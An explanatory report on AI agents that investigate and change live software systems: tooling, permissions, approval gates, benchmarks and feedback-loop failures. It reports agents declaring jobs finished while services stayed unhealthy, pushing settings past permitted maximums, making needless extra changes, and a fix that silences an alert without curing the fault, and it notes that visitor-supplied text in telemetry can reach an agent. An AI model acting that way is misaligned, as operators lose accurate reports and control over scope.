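# Feedback loops between AI agents and deployment, logging and monitoring systems

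## What is an agent connected to when it works on a live system?

An operations agent is an AI agent that investigates or changes running software systems. Some are sold for this purpose, and others are coding agents that a team has given access to its servers. The agent reads the records that a running system produces about itself, works out what has gone wrong, and may then change the code, the settings or the machines. A change to the system also changes the records it produces, which the agent reads next, creating a feedback loop. How the loop behaves depends on what the agent can read, what it can change, and who reviews its changes before they take effect.

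### A model that calls tools

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot search a database or restart a server on its own, so the software around it supplies tools, which are named operations, each with a description and a list of the inputs it accepts. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the software runs the tool and returns the result as text. The model then writes another request or stops.

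Given the complaint "checkout is slow", an agent might fetch the last hour of error messages, find timeouts, ask for a list of recent software releases, and notice one from just before the trouble began. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems in network and IT operations, calls a system agentic if it keeps state across steps, selects tools or actions, and carries out plans of several steps. Some of those steps may require human approval. An agent trace is the record of what the agent read, decided and did.

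### From a code change to the people who use it

An online shop might run its checkout as a separate service. A developer edits the code that handles discount codes and saves the edit to the repository, which holds the source code and its change history. This starts the deployment pipeline, a series of automatic steps often called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery). The pipeline builds the code into a runnable package, usually a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. It tests the package and installs it in staging, a copy of the shop without real customers. Finally, it installs the package in production, the live environment that customers use.

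Careful teams release to production in stages. In a canary release, the new version first receives a small share of the traffic, and it receives the rest only if it performs well. If it performs badly, the team restores the previous version, which is called a rollback.

An agent can connect at any point along this path, and the point nearest to production doesn't always give it the most power. If a pipeline automatically deploys whatever lands in the repository, an agent that can write to the repository can change production without connecting to a production server. An agent's authority is therefore everything it can cause, directly or through other systems that act on what it writes.

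### What the system reports about itself

Telemetry is the data that a running system emits about itself. OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises this data, and its *Observability primer* divides the data into logs, metrics and traces.

A log is a timestamped message. The primer's sample line records that someone requested the site's front page at 13:26:23 on a February day in 2021. A metric is a number aggregated over a period, such as "3% of checkout requests failed in the last five minutes". A trace follows a single request through the services that handle it, and consists of spans, one for each piece of work. If a customer waits two seconds and the database span takes 1.9 of them, the trace shows where to look. (This kind of trace is telemetry. It has nothing to do with the agent trace, despite the name.)

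Engineers put these signals on dashboards, which are screens of charts. A dashboard might show memory use next to error rate, with a vertical line at each release. Engineers also write alerts, which are rules that send a message when a signal crosses a threshold. For example, an alert might message the on-call engineer if more than 2% of requests fail for five minutes.

All of this gives only a partial view of the system. Bilal and colleagues point out that different failures can produce similar metric values, teams keep only a sample of traces, and log quality varies between components. Some of the data also comes from outside the company. OpenTelemetry's examples of data attached to a span include the query part of the web address and the browser's name for itself, both of which the visitor's machine supplies. Anyone who can send the shop a request can therefore put some text into its telemetry,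 which is a security concern when a language model reads it.

### What an agent can change, and what permits it

Code is the slowest thing to change. Configuration is faster to change because it consists of settings that a program or its platform reads from outside the code, such as how much memory the checkout service may use. A feature flag is a setting that switches part of a program on or off without a new release, so the shop could turn off discount codes in seconds. A program can also create, resize or delete the servers and databases by sending a short request to the cloud provider's API (application programming interface).

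When an agent sends a request to a live system, the system checks a credential, a key or token that identifies the caller and carries certain permissions. A credential without permission to delete the customer database protects it even if the model doesn't follow an instruction to leave it alone. The principle of least privilege is to give each person or program only the permissions its task requires. This limits the blast radius, meaning how much of a system and how many users one action can harm.

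Connecting an agent to all these systems used to take a custom connector for each. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). MCP's own introduction compares it to a USB-C port. The AI application, called the host, contains a client that talks to an MCP server. The server is a small program that offers operations on a system, such as the shop's log store, as tools. The client asks for the list of tools, the model picks one, and the client sends the call and returns the result. If a call fails because of a bad input, the model receives the error message as text and can correct the input and retry.

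The protocol is widely used. In its July release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits, but automated builds download the same package repeatedly, so this doesn't measure the number of users. In the same announcement, a director at Honeycomb, which sells tools for exploring telemetry, says agents make nearly 20% of all monthly interactive queries on its service. This is a vendor's figure about its own customers, and it covers only reading telemetry.

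The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does little by itself to restrain an agent. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the current specification for this part of the protocol, the model can discover and call tools automatically. The specification says a human "SHOULD" always be able to deny a call, which in technical standards means a recommendation, not a requirement. Servers can also label a tool as read-only or destructive, and a tool with no label counts as potentially destructive, but these labels are only hints. In a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a server could label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, and advises anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox (an isolated environment). The closest working equivalent to filtering tools by these labels is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on, according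 to the post.

### Four degrees of connection, one fault

Suppose the shop runs its checkout on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines, and limits each checkout container to 512 MiB of memory (a MiB is roughly a megabyte). According to Kubernetes' *Assign Memory Resources to Containers and Pods*, a container may not use more memory than its limit. T-Systems' *What Should I Do If the OOM Killer Is Triggered*, a cloud provider's support page, shows that a container that tries to exceed its limit gets the status `OOMKilled` (for "out of memory"), exits with code 137 and restarts automatically.

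At 18:07 the new discount code goes live with a memory leak, because it stores the result of every lookup and never discards any. The container starts out using 212 MiB of memory, uses 100 MiB more each hour, and crashes after three hours, losing any orders in progress. It then restarts and the cycle repeats. The shop's alert for three crashes within eight hours fires at 03:07.

With read-only access, the agent queries the telemetry and the repository. It finds the crashes, sees memory climbing in the same sawtooth pattern before each one, and matches the start of the pattern to the 18:07 release. It then advises the on-call engineer to roll back, and the engineer decides what to do and carries it out.

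An agent that can *propose* also writes the remediation, the change meant to fix the fault. It might write an edit that raises the memory limit to 1,024 MiB, or a correction to the discount code, and submit it for review. It does not have permission to apply either change.

An agent that can *act after approval* holds a credential that can perform the rollback. Its request stops at an approval gate, where a proposed change waits until a person or an automatic rule allows it. The engineer approves from bed, and the agent performs the rollback. Only the gate keeps the agent from using its credential without approval, even though the process can feel much like reviewing a proposal.

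An agent that can *act alone* rolls back at 03:10 and leaves a note for the morning. Teams can limit such an agent to a short list of actions, for example only restarts and rollbacks of the checkout service.

None of the four makes it easier to choose a remedy. A restart delays the problem by three hours. A rollback ends the leak, but it also removes everything else in the release, and the memory charts won't show whether that includes an urgent security fix.

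Bilal and colleagues also use a ladder with four rungs. Their bottom two rungs are for different kinds of agent that only read, the third combines proposals with limited execution, and the top is for an agent that continuously detects, repairs and verifies. Of the 13 operational systems they found evaluated in the literature up to August 2026, eight only read and five belong on the third rung. None demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. They add that some companies describe their systems only in product documents or not at all, so the count reflects published evidence more than what is in use.

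### Where the loop closes

Suppose the agent raises the memory limit at 03:10 instead of rolling back. The container restarts under the new limit and uses 212 MiB out of 1,024, or 21%. Just after its earlier restarts, the same 212 MiB was 41% of the old limit. When the agent checks its work, memory usage looks better than at any time since the release.

The leak is still there. At 100 MiB an hour, the container now takes a little over eight hours to fill, so the next crash comes at about 11:15 in the morning, when more customers are shopping. The crashes are now more than eight hours apart, so the alert for three crashes within eight hours never fires again. The checkout keeps failing about three times a day, and nothing prompts a person or agent to investigate.

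Bilal and colleagues treat operations in general as a control loop in which the controller sees only part of the system. One turn of the loop runs like this:

$$(x_t,\ a_t) \longrightarrow x_{t+1} \longrightarrow o_{t+1}$$

Here $x_t$ is the true state of the system at time $t$, $o_t$ is what the tools show of it, and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes. The agent sees only $o_t$, never $x_t$, and may choose only actions that its rung on the ladder allows. The next state, $x_{t+1}$, depends on $x_t$, $a_t$ and some randomness, and it determines what the tools show next. Each reading therefore mixes the effects of the agent's own earlier actions with everything else that affects the system.

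An agent with read-only access can't change the system directly, but its advice still has effects whenever someone follows it. If the agent had only advised raising the limit, and the engineer had done so at 03:10, the telemetry would have looked exactly the same afterwards. Granados describes a model without any tools as suggesting steps while the user becomes "its hands". He complains that this wastes the user's time, but it also describes a feedback loop that closes through a person. The person slows the loop and may catch a bad idea if they check the advice before applying it, which they are less likely to do at 03:10.

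### How an agent differs from an autoscaler

Feedback loops in operations are much older than language models. An autoscaler is a standard example: it adds copies of a service when load rises and removes them when load falls. The one in Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* runs every 15 seconds by default and applies one formula:

$$\text{desired copies} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{current metric value}}{\text{desired metric value}} \right\rceil$$

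The brackets mean rounding up. Say the shop runs three copies of the checkout service, with a target of 400 MiB of memory each, and the leak has pushed the average to 480 MiB. Three times 480 divided by 400 is 3.6, which rounds up to 4, so the autoscaler starts a fourth copy. The autoscaler does nothing if the average is within 10% of the target.

This is the wrong response to a leak. The fourth copy takes its share of the discount lookups and starts leaking too, and the autoscaler can't find out why. An agent could read the code and find the cause. But the autoscaler's mistakes stay small because it can change only the number of copies, up to a maximum that an engineer has set, and text in a log can't influence it. Its designers also planned for bad data and overreaction. When some copies report no metrics, the formula uses whatever value makes the change smaller. Before removing copies,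 the autoscaler takes the highest number it recommended in the last five minutes, so that it doesn't remove a copy only to start it again a moment later.

An operations agent reads free text as well as numbers, can choose any action its credentials permit, and can respond differently to the same evidence on two occasions. Anyone who knows an autoscaler's settings can work out what it will do next, but to learn how often an agent correctly identifies the cause of a fault, someone has to test it on faults whose causes are already known.

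## What do operations agents do today, and how often are they right?

Companies that write about their own operations agents usually let the agent investigate but have a person make any change to production. They report how fast their agents work far more often than how accurate they are. Better evidence on accuracy comes from benchmarks, in which researchers break a running system and check whether an agent can find or fix the fault.

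### Kiro: the agent investigates, the engineer decides

Kiro is a coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS). The team that runs its servers uses Kiro CLI, the command-line version, to investigate alarms, as Somarouthu describes in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*.

When an alarm becomes a ticket, a program that watches the ticket queue starts a separate agent session for it. The agent starts with an index of 107 playbooks, each covering one kind of problem, and opens the one that fits. It then queries logs, cloud accounts, deployment pipelines and code through MCP servers, and passes routine searches to cheaper models. For ambiguous judgement calls, it consults models from three providers and gathers more evidence if they disagree. It then adds its diagnosis to the ticket, linking each claim to the query that produced it.

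At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm went off because responses from one of the models Kiro serves were stalling partway through. The agent posted its diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. It had narrowed the cause to either a production bug or capacity scaling, and the engineer on call had to choose between escalating and addressing the bug. The team picked this case as its showpiece, but even here the agent did not identify a single cause, and Somarouthu doesn't say which of the two was right.

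The agent's cloud credentials are read-only by default and last for one session, and a request for administrator rights returns an error. The agent may draft a code change for people to review, but only people may resolve a ticket or change its severity. Reads make up 96.9% of its tool calls, though a single call among the rest could matter more than all the reads.

The agent runs about 250 investigations in a typical month, and the median one takes 13.6 minutes. Somarouthu doesn't report how many reach the right cause, arguing that people trust output they can verify rather than claims about accuracy. That is reasonable when an engineer reads the report before acting, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether the agent could work without one.

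### LaunchDarkly: from an alert to a proposed fix

At LaunchDarkly, which sells feature-flag software, agents also write the fix. *Stories from the Factory Floor* (Salem, 2026) describes three agents, built with the coding tool Cursor, that turn an alert into a pull request (a proposed code change that waits for review).

The triage agent reads the alert, the logs and the state of the deployment, and posts a summary. If it judges the problem real with at least medium confidence, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket in Jira, a tool for tracking work. The validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and call in a person. After approval, the implementation agent edits the code, opens a pull request and asks the on-call engineer to review it. It can do this only in repositories the team has listed.

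Passing work between the agents was harder than building any one of them. In an early version, an emoji on a Slack message was supposed to trigger the next agent. When it didn't, the chain stalled and there was no ticket to retry. Agents now hand off work by changing the Jira ticket, so a failed step leaves a record. The team also had to stop repeated alerts from producing duplicate fixes.

Salem reports that the validator catches overconfident plans, but doesn't say how many, or how many pull requests the engineers accept. Triage and validation both run on a heavier reasoning model, while a cheaper one writes the code. If the triage agent and the validator use the same model, the validator may miss the same problems the triage agent misses.

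### Which agents can change production without a person?

AWS has published a similar chain for its customers. Its DevOps Agent investigates an alarm and writes a mitigation plan. When the plan is finished, Kiro CLI starts automatically on a build server, with permission to read files, write files and run shell commands without asking for approval. Kiro CLI may edit at most three files, and then opens a pull request. The pipeline deploys the change only after a developer approves it. AWS says customers and partners reported 94% root cause accuracy during the preview, but doesn't say how they measured it or on which incidents.

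Snowflake, a data company, runs an agent on its internal data pipelines, the scheduled jobs that move and transform its data. On average, the agent opens a pull request less than 16 minutes after detecting a failure, and a person decides what ships. Snowflake reports hundreds of merged pull requests over five months. This shows that the agent is useful, but working out how often it's right would also require the number of pull requests that engineers rejected.

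*Claude on call*, by an engineer who looks after Anthropic's build and test pipeline, describes using Claude as the first responder to failures there. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. In one case, about 44 tests on a new service had stopped running. Claude traced this to a feature flag turned on that morning and said it would be safe to turn off. A colleague turned it off, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal.

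The same engineer has built another agent, which runs with his permissions and handles gradual releases. It manages canary traffic, watches telemetry for problems and turns feature flags up or down without a person reviewing each change first.

Among companies that sell operations agents, ResolveAI offers customers the most automation. Its Primary On-call product receives the page (the message that would otherwise go to an on-call engineer), investigates, and then closes the alert, mitigates the problem or escalates to a person. It can mitigate without asking wherever the customer's policy permits. After acting, it compares the system with its normal baseline and keeps monitoring until the recovery is stable. ResolveAI says the product handles up to 80% of paged alerts without a person, but that is the best case, and some of those alerts may not have needed a repair.

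### Diagnosis and repair on the same faults

Several benchmarks are named after site reliability engineering (SRE), the work of keeping services running. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems on live Kubernetes systems. The agent submits a written diagnosis and then attempts a repair. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts matched a human expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. After the repair attempt, a program tests whether the fault is gone and the system is healthy again.

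The researchers ran every agent three times on each problem, both with and without noise. Noise means small disturbances that are unrelated to the fault and clear up by themselves, such as a container restarting. The table gives each success rate without noise first, then with noise. Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Stratus is a research agent designed for operations.

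| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% → 62.6% | 75.6% → 76.3% | 60.7% → 53.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% → 59.3% | 63.7% → 61.9% | 53.3% → 45.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% → 51.5% | 78.5% → 61.1% | 54.8% → 39.6% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% → 38.1% | 40.4% → 41.9% | 27.4% → 26.7% |

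In runs without noise, Claude Code found the cause and fixed the fault about 61% of the time. It found the cause but failed to fix the fault in 12% of runs, fixed the fault after a wrong diagnosis in 15%, and did neither in 12%.

Those 15 fixes weren't all luck. Sometimes an agent applies the usual remedy for a familiar symptom, and it works. At other times it sees that the failure persists and tries something else. Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.82 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 1.88 after a correct one. Extra attempts do little harm in a benchmark, but in production each one is another change to a system that customers are using.

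Noise lowered every agent's diagnosis score. Clark and colleagues read the agent traces and found that the agents always treated the first plausible anomaly as the fault they were looking for. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it was unrelated to the disturbance the agent was investigating.

SREGym also gives newer results on problems from two older benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench. Jha et al. originally reported in *ITBench* that agents resolved 11.4% of its SRE scenarios. Clark and colleagues moved 34 problems from the two benchmarks into SREGym, where Claude Code correctly diagnosed 74.5% of them without noise and repaired 71.6%. The two sets of results use different scenarios and checks, so the gap doesn't measure progress precisely, but agents have clearly become better at these problems.

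On 13 problems with unfamiliar kinds of failure, which the older benchmarks lack, Claude Code's rate of both diagnosing and repairing the failure fell from 60.8% to 28.2%, and Codex's fell from 57.8% to 15.4%. One problem simulates a failing disk by making some data reads return errors. Stratus and Claude Code each tried it three times, blamed the application's code every time, and never proposed checking the disk.

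### Tests of diagnosis alone

Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), built with IBM, tests whether a model can name the components that caused a Kubernetes incident. The score is average precision at full recall, so a model gets credit only if it names every true cause, and it loses some of that credit for each false cause it names. At the launch in May, frontier models scored below 50%. On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first at 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview at 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.5%.

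An agent can also name the right cause without collecting enough evidence. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) scores both whether the agent named the right cause and whether it collected the evidence a sound investigation would need. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites the *Cloud-OpsBench* results as 76% accuracy on the cause and 38% on the evidence. If both rates cover the same cases, at least half of the correct diagnoses came without the full evidence. To check one of those, an engineer would have to redo part of the investigation.

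ResolveAI trained SRE-1, a 27-billion-parameter model, specifically to find the causes of production alerts. In the company's own test, training raised the pass rate of a single investigation from 6.9% to 38.8% on the same incidents with the same tools. The company also says that five SRE-1 investigations combined match the strongest frontier model it tested, at lower cost, on 49 difficult cases run five times each.

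The training gain may well be real, since ResolveAI held the incidents and the tools constant. But the company chose the cases, graded the answers, and offers SRE-1 only through its own product, so outsiders can't easily check the result. In the same press release, ResolveAI claims "up to 95% root-cause accuracy" for customers' investigations. That figure is a best case across customers' alerts, so it is consistent with the pass rate on hard incidents, but a buyer who relies on it alone will expect too much when a hard incident occurs.

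### Tests of repair

A repair score depends heavily on what counts as repaired. According to Fu and colleagues, ITBench counts a scenario as mitigated when its alert clears. Clark and colleagues report that a loop that only restarts containers can pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems this way without fixing the defect. Raising the leaking checkout service's memory limit would pass the same kind of test.

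Incident-Arena is stricter. Fu and colleagues built 20 tasks on three realistic applications, including the open-source online shop Saleor. The agent has an hour, read-only access to telemetry and narrow permissions for making repairs. After it finishes, a verifier sends fresh traffic for three minutes and measures errors and delays. The verifier also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds, and checks that the agent stayed within its allowed scope and left protected data intact. A run passes only if it meets all these conditions.

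The best of ten configurations, which used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu, passed 64.3% of the time. The failures include wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that caused damage elsewhere. The benchmark is small and its tasks target known weaknesses of frontier models, so an agent might do better on typical incidents. This score is still the most relevant one here for a team considering letting an agent act.

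Real incidents also overlap and start without notice. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about sixty faults into each of three applications over an hour, with around six active at any moment. They called the agent every two minutes and gave it the alerts so far. The benchmark removed each fault after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counted only if the agent made it before then. The score, out of 100, gives equal credit for grouping the right alerts, locating the cause and repairing the fault, in that order.

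The best score was 41.3, from an agent that groups alerts with fixed rules and calls a language model once per turn. A runbook of fixed rules with no language model came second, at 33.5. The runbook repaired 2.4% of the faults in time, the highest share of any method.

Tian and colleagues deliberately made this test harsh. They ran it only with Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget under $8 a run, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. The short time limit also penalises slow agents as much as mistaken ones. In runs with five faults, a basic agent called ReAct handled 16.7% of them from start to finish, compared with none under the full load. Those shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the load may not explain the whole difference.

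### Where Claude helps on call, and where it misleads

Palcuie is an engineer on the Anthropic team that keeps Claude running. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, given at QCon London in March 2026, he says that Claude can't fix its own incidents. He divides incident response into observing, orienting (working out what the observations mean), deciding and acting. He calls Claude superhuman at observing but has watched it go wrong when orienting.

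Palcuie's best example of observing comes from New Year's Eve, when requests to one of the Claude models began to fail. Claude queried the error logs and found a bug in the image-handling code. It then pulled some of the failing requests, noticed that each contained exactly 22 images, and traced them to about 200 accounts. These were part of a batch of roughly 4,000 automatically registered accounts, most of which had not yet sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have stopped after filing the bug.

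The failure involves a cache of intermediate results for the text so far, which Claude's servers store while it writes an answer so that they don't have to recompute everything for each new word. If the servers lose this cache, they have to process many prompts again, and on Palcuie's charts requests then roughly double just as errors appear. Claude looks at the chart, says that request volume has increased, and recommends more servers, although the lost cache caused both the extra requests and the errors. The autoscaler made much the same mistake with the leaking checkout service, but Claude makes it despite being able to read far more than one metric.

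Palcuie has corrected Claude six or seven times for confusing correlation with cause. He can write the lesson into its instructions, but he expects it to repeat the mistake in the next situation they don't cover. He also worries that a new colleague would believe Claude's explanation. In post-incident reports, he finds Claude good at assembling the timeline but bad at identifying root causes, because it settles on one cause when several contributed.

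This is one engineer's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and he gives no error rate. But he works for the company that sells Claude, so he has little reason to exaggerate its faults. His account also fits what Clark and colleagues measured, since their agents also settled on the first plausible anomaly. To prevent this, the Kiro team requires its agent to test and rule out competing explanations before it states a conclusion. Somarouthu says this helped more than any model upgrade.

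### Why a good diagnosis doesn't make it safe to act alone

Agents often fail to fix a fault even after diagnosing it correctly. In tests without noise, Claude Code, the best agent at diagnosis in the SREGym benchmark, failed to repair 16% of the faults it had diagnosed correctly. Fu and colleagues cite a worse result from another benchmark, R2Act, where agents chose an invalid recovery action for 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents.

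Errors also do more harm when an agent acts on its diagnosis before anyone has read it. Suppose the Kiro team's agent had the 94% accuracy that AWS reports for its DevOps Agent. At 250 investigations a month, it would get 15 wrong. If engineers review the diagnoses, they get 15 misleading reports, some of which waste an hour. An agent acting alone could make 15 changes aimed at the wrong cause, and the accuracy figure doesn't measure whether those changes would be harmless restarts or would delete data.

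An agent can leave a system worse off than if it had done nothing. Tian and colleagues compared each run with one in which nobody intervened. Four of the agents increased the amount of traffic with errors or long delays by 24% to 50% when they used Kimi K2.5, but reduced it when they used GPT-5.6 Luna. The ReAct agent did the opposite, and about 35% of its actions with GPT-5.6 Luna fell outside the part of the system that the incident affected.

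Engineers also make mistakes, so the fair comparison is between agents and engineers, but few of these benchmarks include human results. One exception is DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs that Fu and colleagues cite. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, while the best automated system safely repaired 17.9%.

An agent that acts on its own must also know when to leave a healthy system alone, because many alerts are false alarms. Fu and colleagues compare seven live-system benchmarks, including their own. Only AIOpsLab includes cases where the right answer is to change nothing, and its coverage of them is partial. A high repair score is therefore weak evidence of how an agent would respond to a false alarm.

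ResolveAI first tests its agent in a trial period on the customer's own alerts. The agent records what it would have done while engineers handle the alerts as usual, and it then takes over only the alert rules where its record is good enough. This is a better basis for trust than a general benchmark score, because it covers the system the agent will work on. But the agent changes nothing during the trial, so the trial can't show how the system would respond to its changes, or how the agent would read the telemetry afterwards.

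## What goes wrong when an agent's actions change the signals it reads?

When an operations agent changes a system, the effects appear late in the system's telemetry and look much like the rest of the data. The agent can therefore diagnose a fault correctly and still make things worse, even without an attacker.

### Acting on old readings

Telemetry describes the past, so an agent may act on an outdated reading and correct the same problem twice. One minute after a fix, an error rate averaged over five minutes still includes four minutes of old failures, and a new copy of a service may take minutes to start. Bilal and colleagues list outdated evidence among the new kinds of failure that these agents bring to operations.

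Suppose the shop's checkout needs 10 copies and has had 4 for some time. At each step the agent reads the number of copies, but the reading is two steps old. It then adds $k$ times the shortfall it sees:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + k\,(10 - x_{t-2})$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of copies at step $t$, and $k$ is the share of the shortfall that the agent corrects in one step. With $k = 1$, it adds every copy that seems to be missing. The first step raises the count from 4 to 10, which is the right number. But the next two readings are still 4, so the agent adds six copies twice more and ends up with 22. When the high counts appear in its readings, it removes too many copies.

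| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$, acts every step | 4 | 10 | 16 | 22 | 22 | 16 | 4 |
| $k = 0.2$, acts every step | 4 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 8.6 | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| $k = 1$, acts every third step | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With $k = 1$, the formula gives a negative number at step 7, so in practice the agent would shut down the whole checkout. Without a lower or upper limit, the swings keep growing. With $k = 0.2$, the count rises slowly, peaks at 10.24 and settles at 10.

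To find the value of $k$ at which the count stops settling and keeps swinging, we can write $e_t$ for the gap between the count and 10. The formula becomes $e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-2}$. If the gap changes by a constant factor $z$ at each step, then $z^3 = z^2 - k$. The gap shrinks to zero only if every solution $z$ has a size below 1, including the complex solutions, which correspond to swings. This holds when $k$ is positive and below $2\sin 18°$, or about 0.62.

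The limit falls as the delay grows, from 2 with fresh readings to 1 with readings one step old and 0.45 with readings three steps old. An agent that behaves well on a test system with fast telemetry could therefore start to oscillate in production, where telemetry is slower, even with the same instructions.

Smaller corrections help, but waiting between corrections works better here. An agent that keeps $k = 1$ and acts only every third step reaches 10 immediately, and its next reading already includes the new copies. To do this, it has to know how long its changes take to appear.

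A language model doesn't apply a fixed $k$, and it can infer that more copies are on their way, but only if it has a record of its earlier actions. If each alert starts a separate session, two alerts about the same shortage may lead two sessions to add six copies each.

### Mistaking its own change for a new fault

Restarting the checkout service drops open connections and empties its caches, so errors may rise for a minute even if the restart was the right fix. An agent that checks the errors too soon may conclude that the fix failed and try something else.

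Incident-Arena, the benchmark with strict repair checks, has the best data on what agents do after a correct fix. Fu and colleagues recorded 1,638 runs in which the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, yet 672 of them failed. In 340 of the failures, the agent declared the job finished while the service was still unhealthy. Sometimes a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress. More often, the agent had not cleaned up damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records.

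Another 329 runs failed a safety check, mostly because the agent kept changing things. In 38 runs, the agent corrected the size of a connection pool and then raised it past the permitted maximum. After a full fix, agents that made no more changes passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that did.

Agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action also did better than those that took at least five, on 11 of the 12 tasks with enough runs to compare. Many of the slower agents were still making changes, so this doesn't show that waiting is harmful. Agents may also have taken longer because the recovery was going badly. Fu and colleagues recommend checking the service under load and leaving the fix alone, which fits both kinds of failure.

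More reasoning helped little. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of a run more than doubled. The uncertainty range for the increase in pass rate includes zero.

### Retries that prolong an overload

Retrying is a sensible response to a brief failure, but it adds work to an already overloaded system. Clark and colleagues built such a fault into SREGym. In a hotel-booking application, calls between services time out after 50 milliseconds, and the caller retries up to 30 times. At 3,000 requests a second, a short burst of processor load makes the calls time out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the burst ends. If every attempt timed out, 3,000 requests a second could become 93,000 attempts.

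Engineers call this a metastable failure, meaning that the system can't recover even after the trigger is gone. The agents reliably found the application's part in such failures, which was visible in its configuration and traces, but none identified both of the interacting causes.

An agent can also cause this kind of overload. If it restarts one of four overloaded copies of a checkout service, the other three have to handle all the traffic until the restart finishes. They slow down further, which gives the agent a reason to restart them too. A limit on restarts per hour would stop this even if the agent never identified the cause.

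### Two controllers and one resource

Two agents can each do their job properly and still work against each other. In an example from *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agent A's task is to delete a virtual machine permanently, while agent B's is to replace the same machine by deleting and recreating it.

Suppose agent A is trying to delete a machine while agent B is trying to replace it. If B deletes the machine first, A's request fails because there is nothing to delete. B then creates the replacement, and A's retry deletes it. If A deletes the machine first, B finds it gone and creates a new one, which A's owner didn't want. The outcome depends on timing, and neither agent can learn from the error messages that another agent is working towards a different result.

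*Taming the Agentic RAN* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) tests a similar conflict between two controllers on a mobile phone network with simulated radio. One reserves more capacity for urgent traffic when delays exceed 18 milliseconds. The other saves energy by cutting total capacity when less than 72% of it is in use. Reserving capacity lowers measured use, so the energy controller cuts the total. The cut increases delays, and the first controller requests more reserved capacity.

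With both controllers running, total capacity moved by an average of 8.4 units out of 51 after the first 40 seconds. The researchers then added an arbiter, a program that checks each change before it takes effect. It rejects changes that would exceed the available capacity and blocks a second change to the same setting for eight seconds. The eight-second block is the waiting rule from the replica example, since the controllers need about seven seconds to see the effect of a change. The average movement fell to 0.4 units, and the rest of the traffic missed its speed target 0.3% of the time, down from 40.2%.

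The arbiter clearly helped, but the experiment is weaker evidence about conflict than Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest. They never ran the energy controller alone, so it is unclear how much of the movement came from the two controllers interacting. The other traffic did even worse when the delay controller ran alone, missing its target 55% of the time. The arbiter rejected 537 changes for exceeding capacity and only 11 for coming too soon, so the waiting rule may have contributed little. Urgent traffic also missed its delay target more often with the arbiter than without it. Both controllers follow simple fixed rules, despite the paper's title.

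Databases prevent such conflicts with locks, which reserve a record for one program until it has finished. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that locks suit agents badly because an agent may run for hours, and its locks would block every other agent that needs the same resource. Two agents may also each wait for the other's lock. A database resolves this by canceling one program and undoing its work, but if an agent has already restarted something, the restart can't be undone.

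### The October 2025 AWS outage

Automation with fixed rules can fail in the same ways. On 19 October 2025, an AWS region in Virginia lost access to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the programs that maintain DynamoDB's DNS records, which translate a service's name into network addresses.

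One program, the Planner, writes plans that assign servers to each name. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. On that night:

1. An Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
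3. The second Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. The delayed Enactor reached the region's main DynamoDB address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then long out of date.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, and with it every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from updating the records, so engineers had to repair them by hand. They found the cause after 50 minutes and restored the records by 2:25 a.m.

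The recovery then set off more loops. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had to renew its claim, or lease, on each of them. There were so many servers that leases timed out before the system could finish renewing them, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had no procedure for this, but they eventually cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting some of the managing machines.

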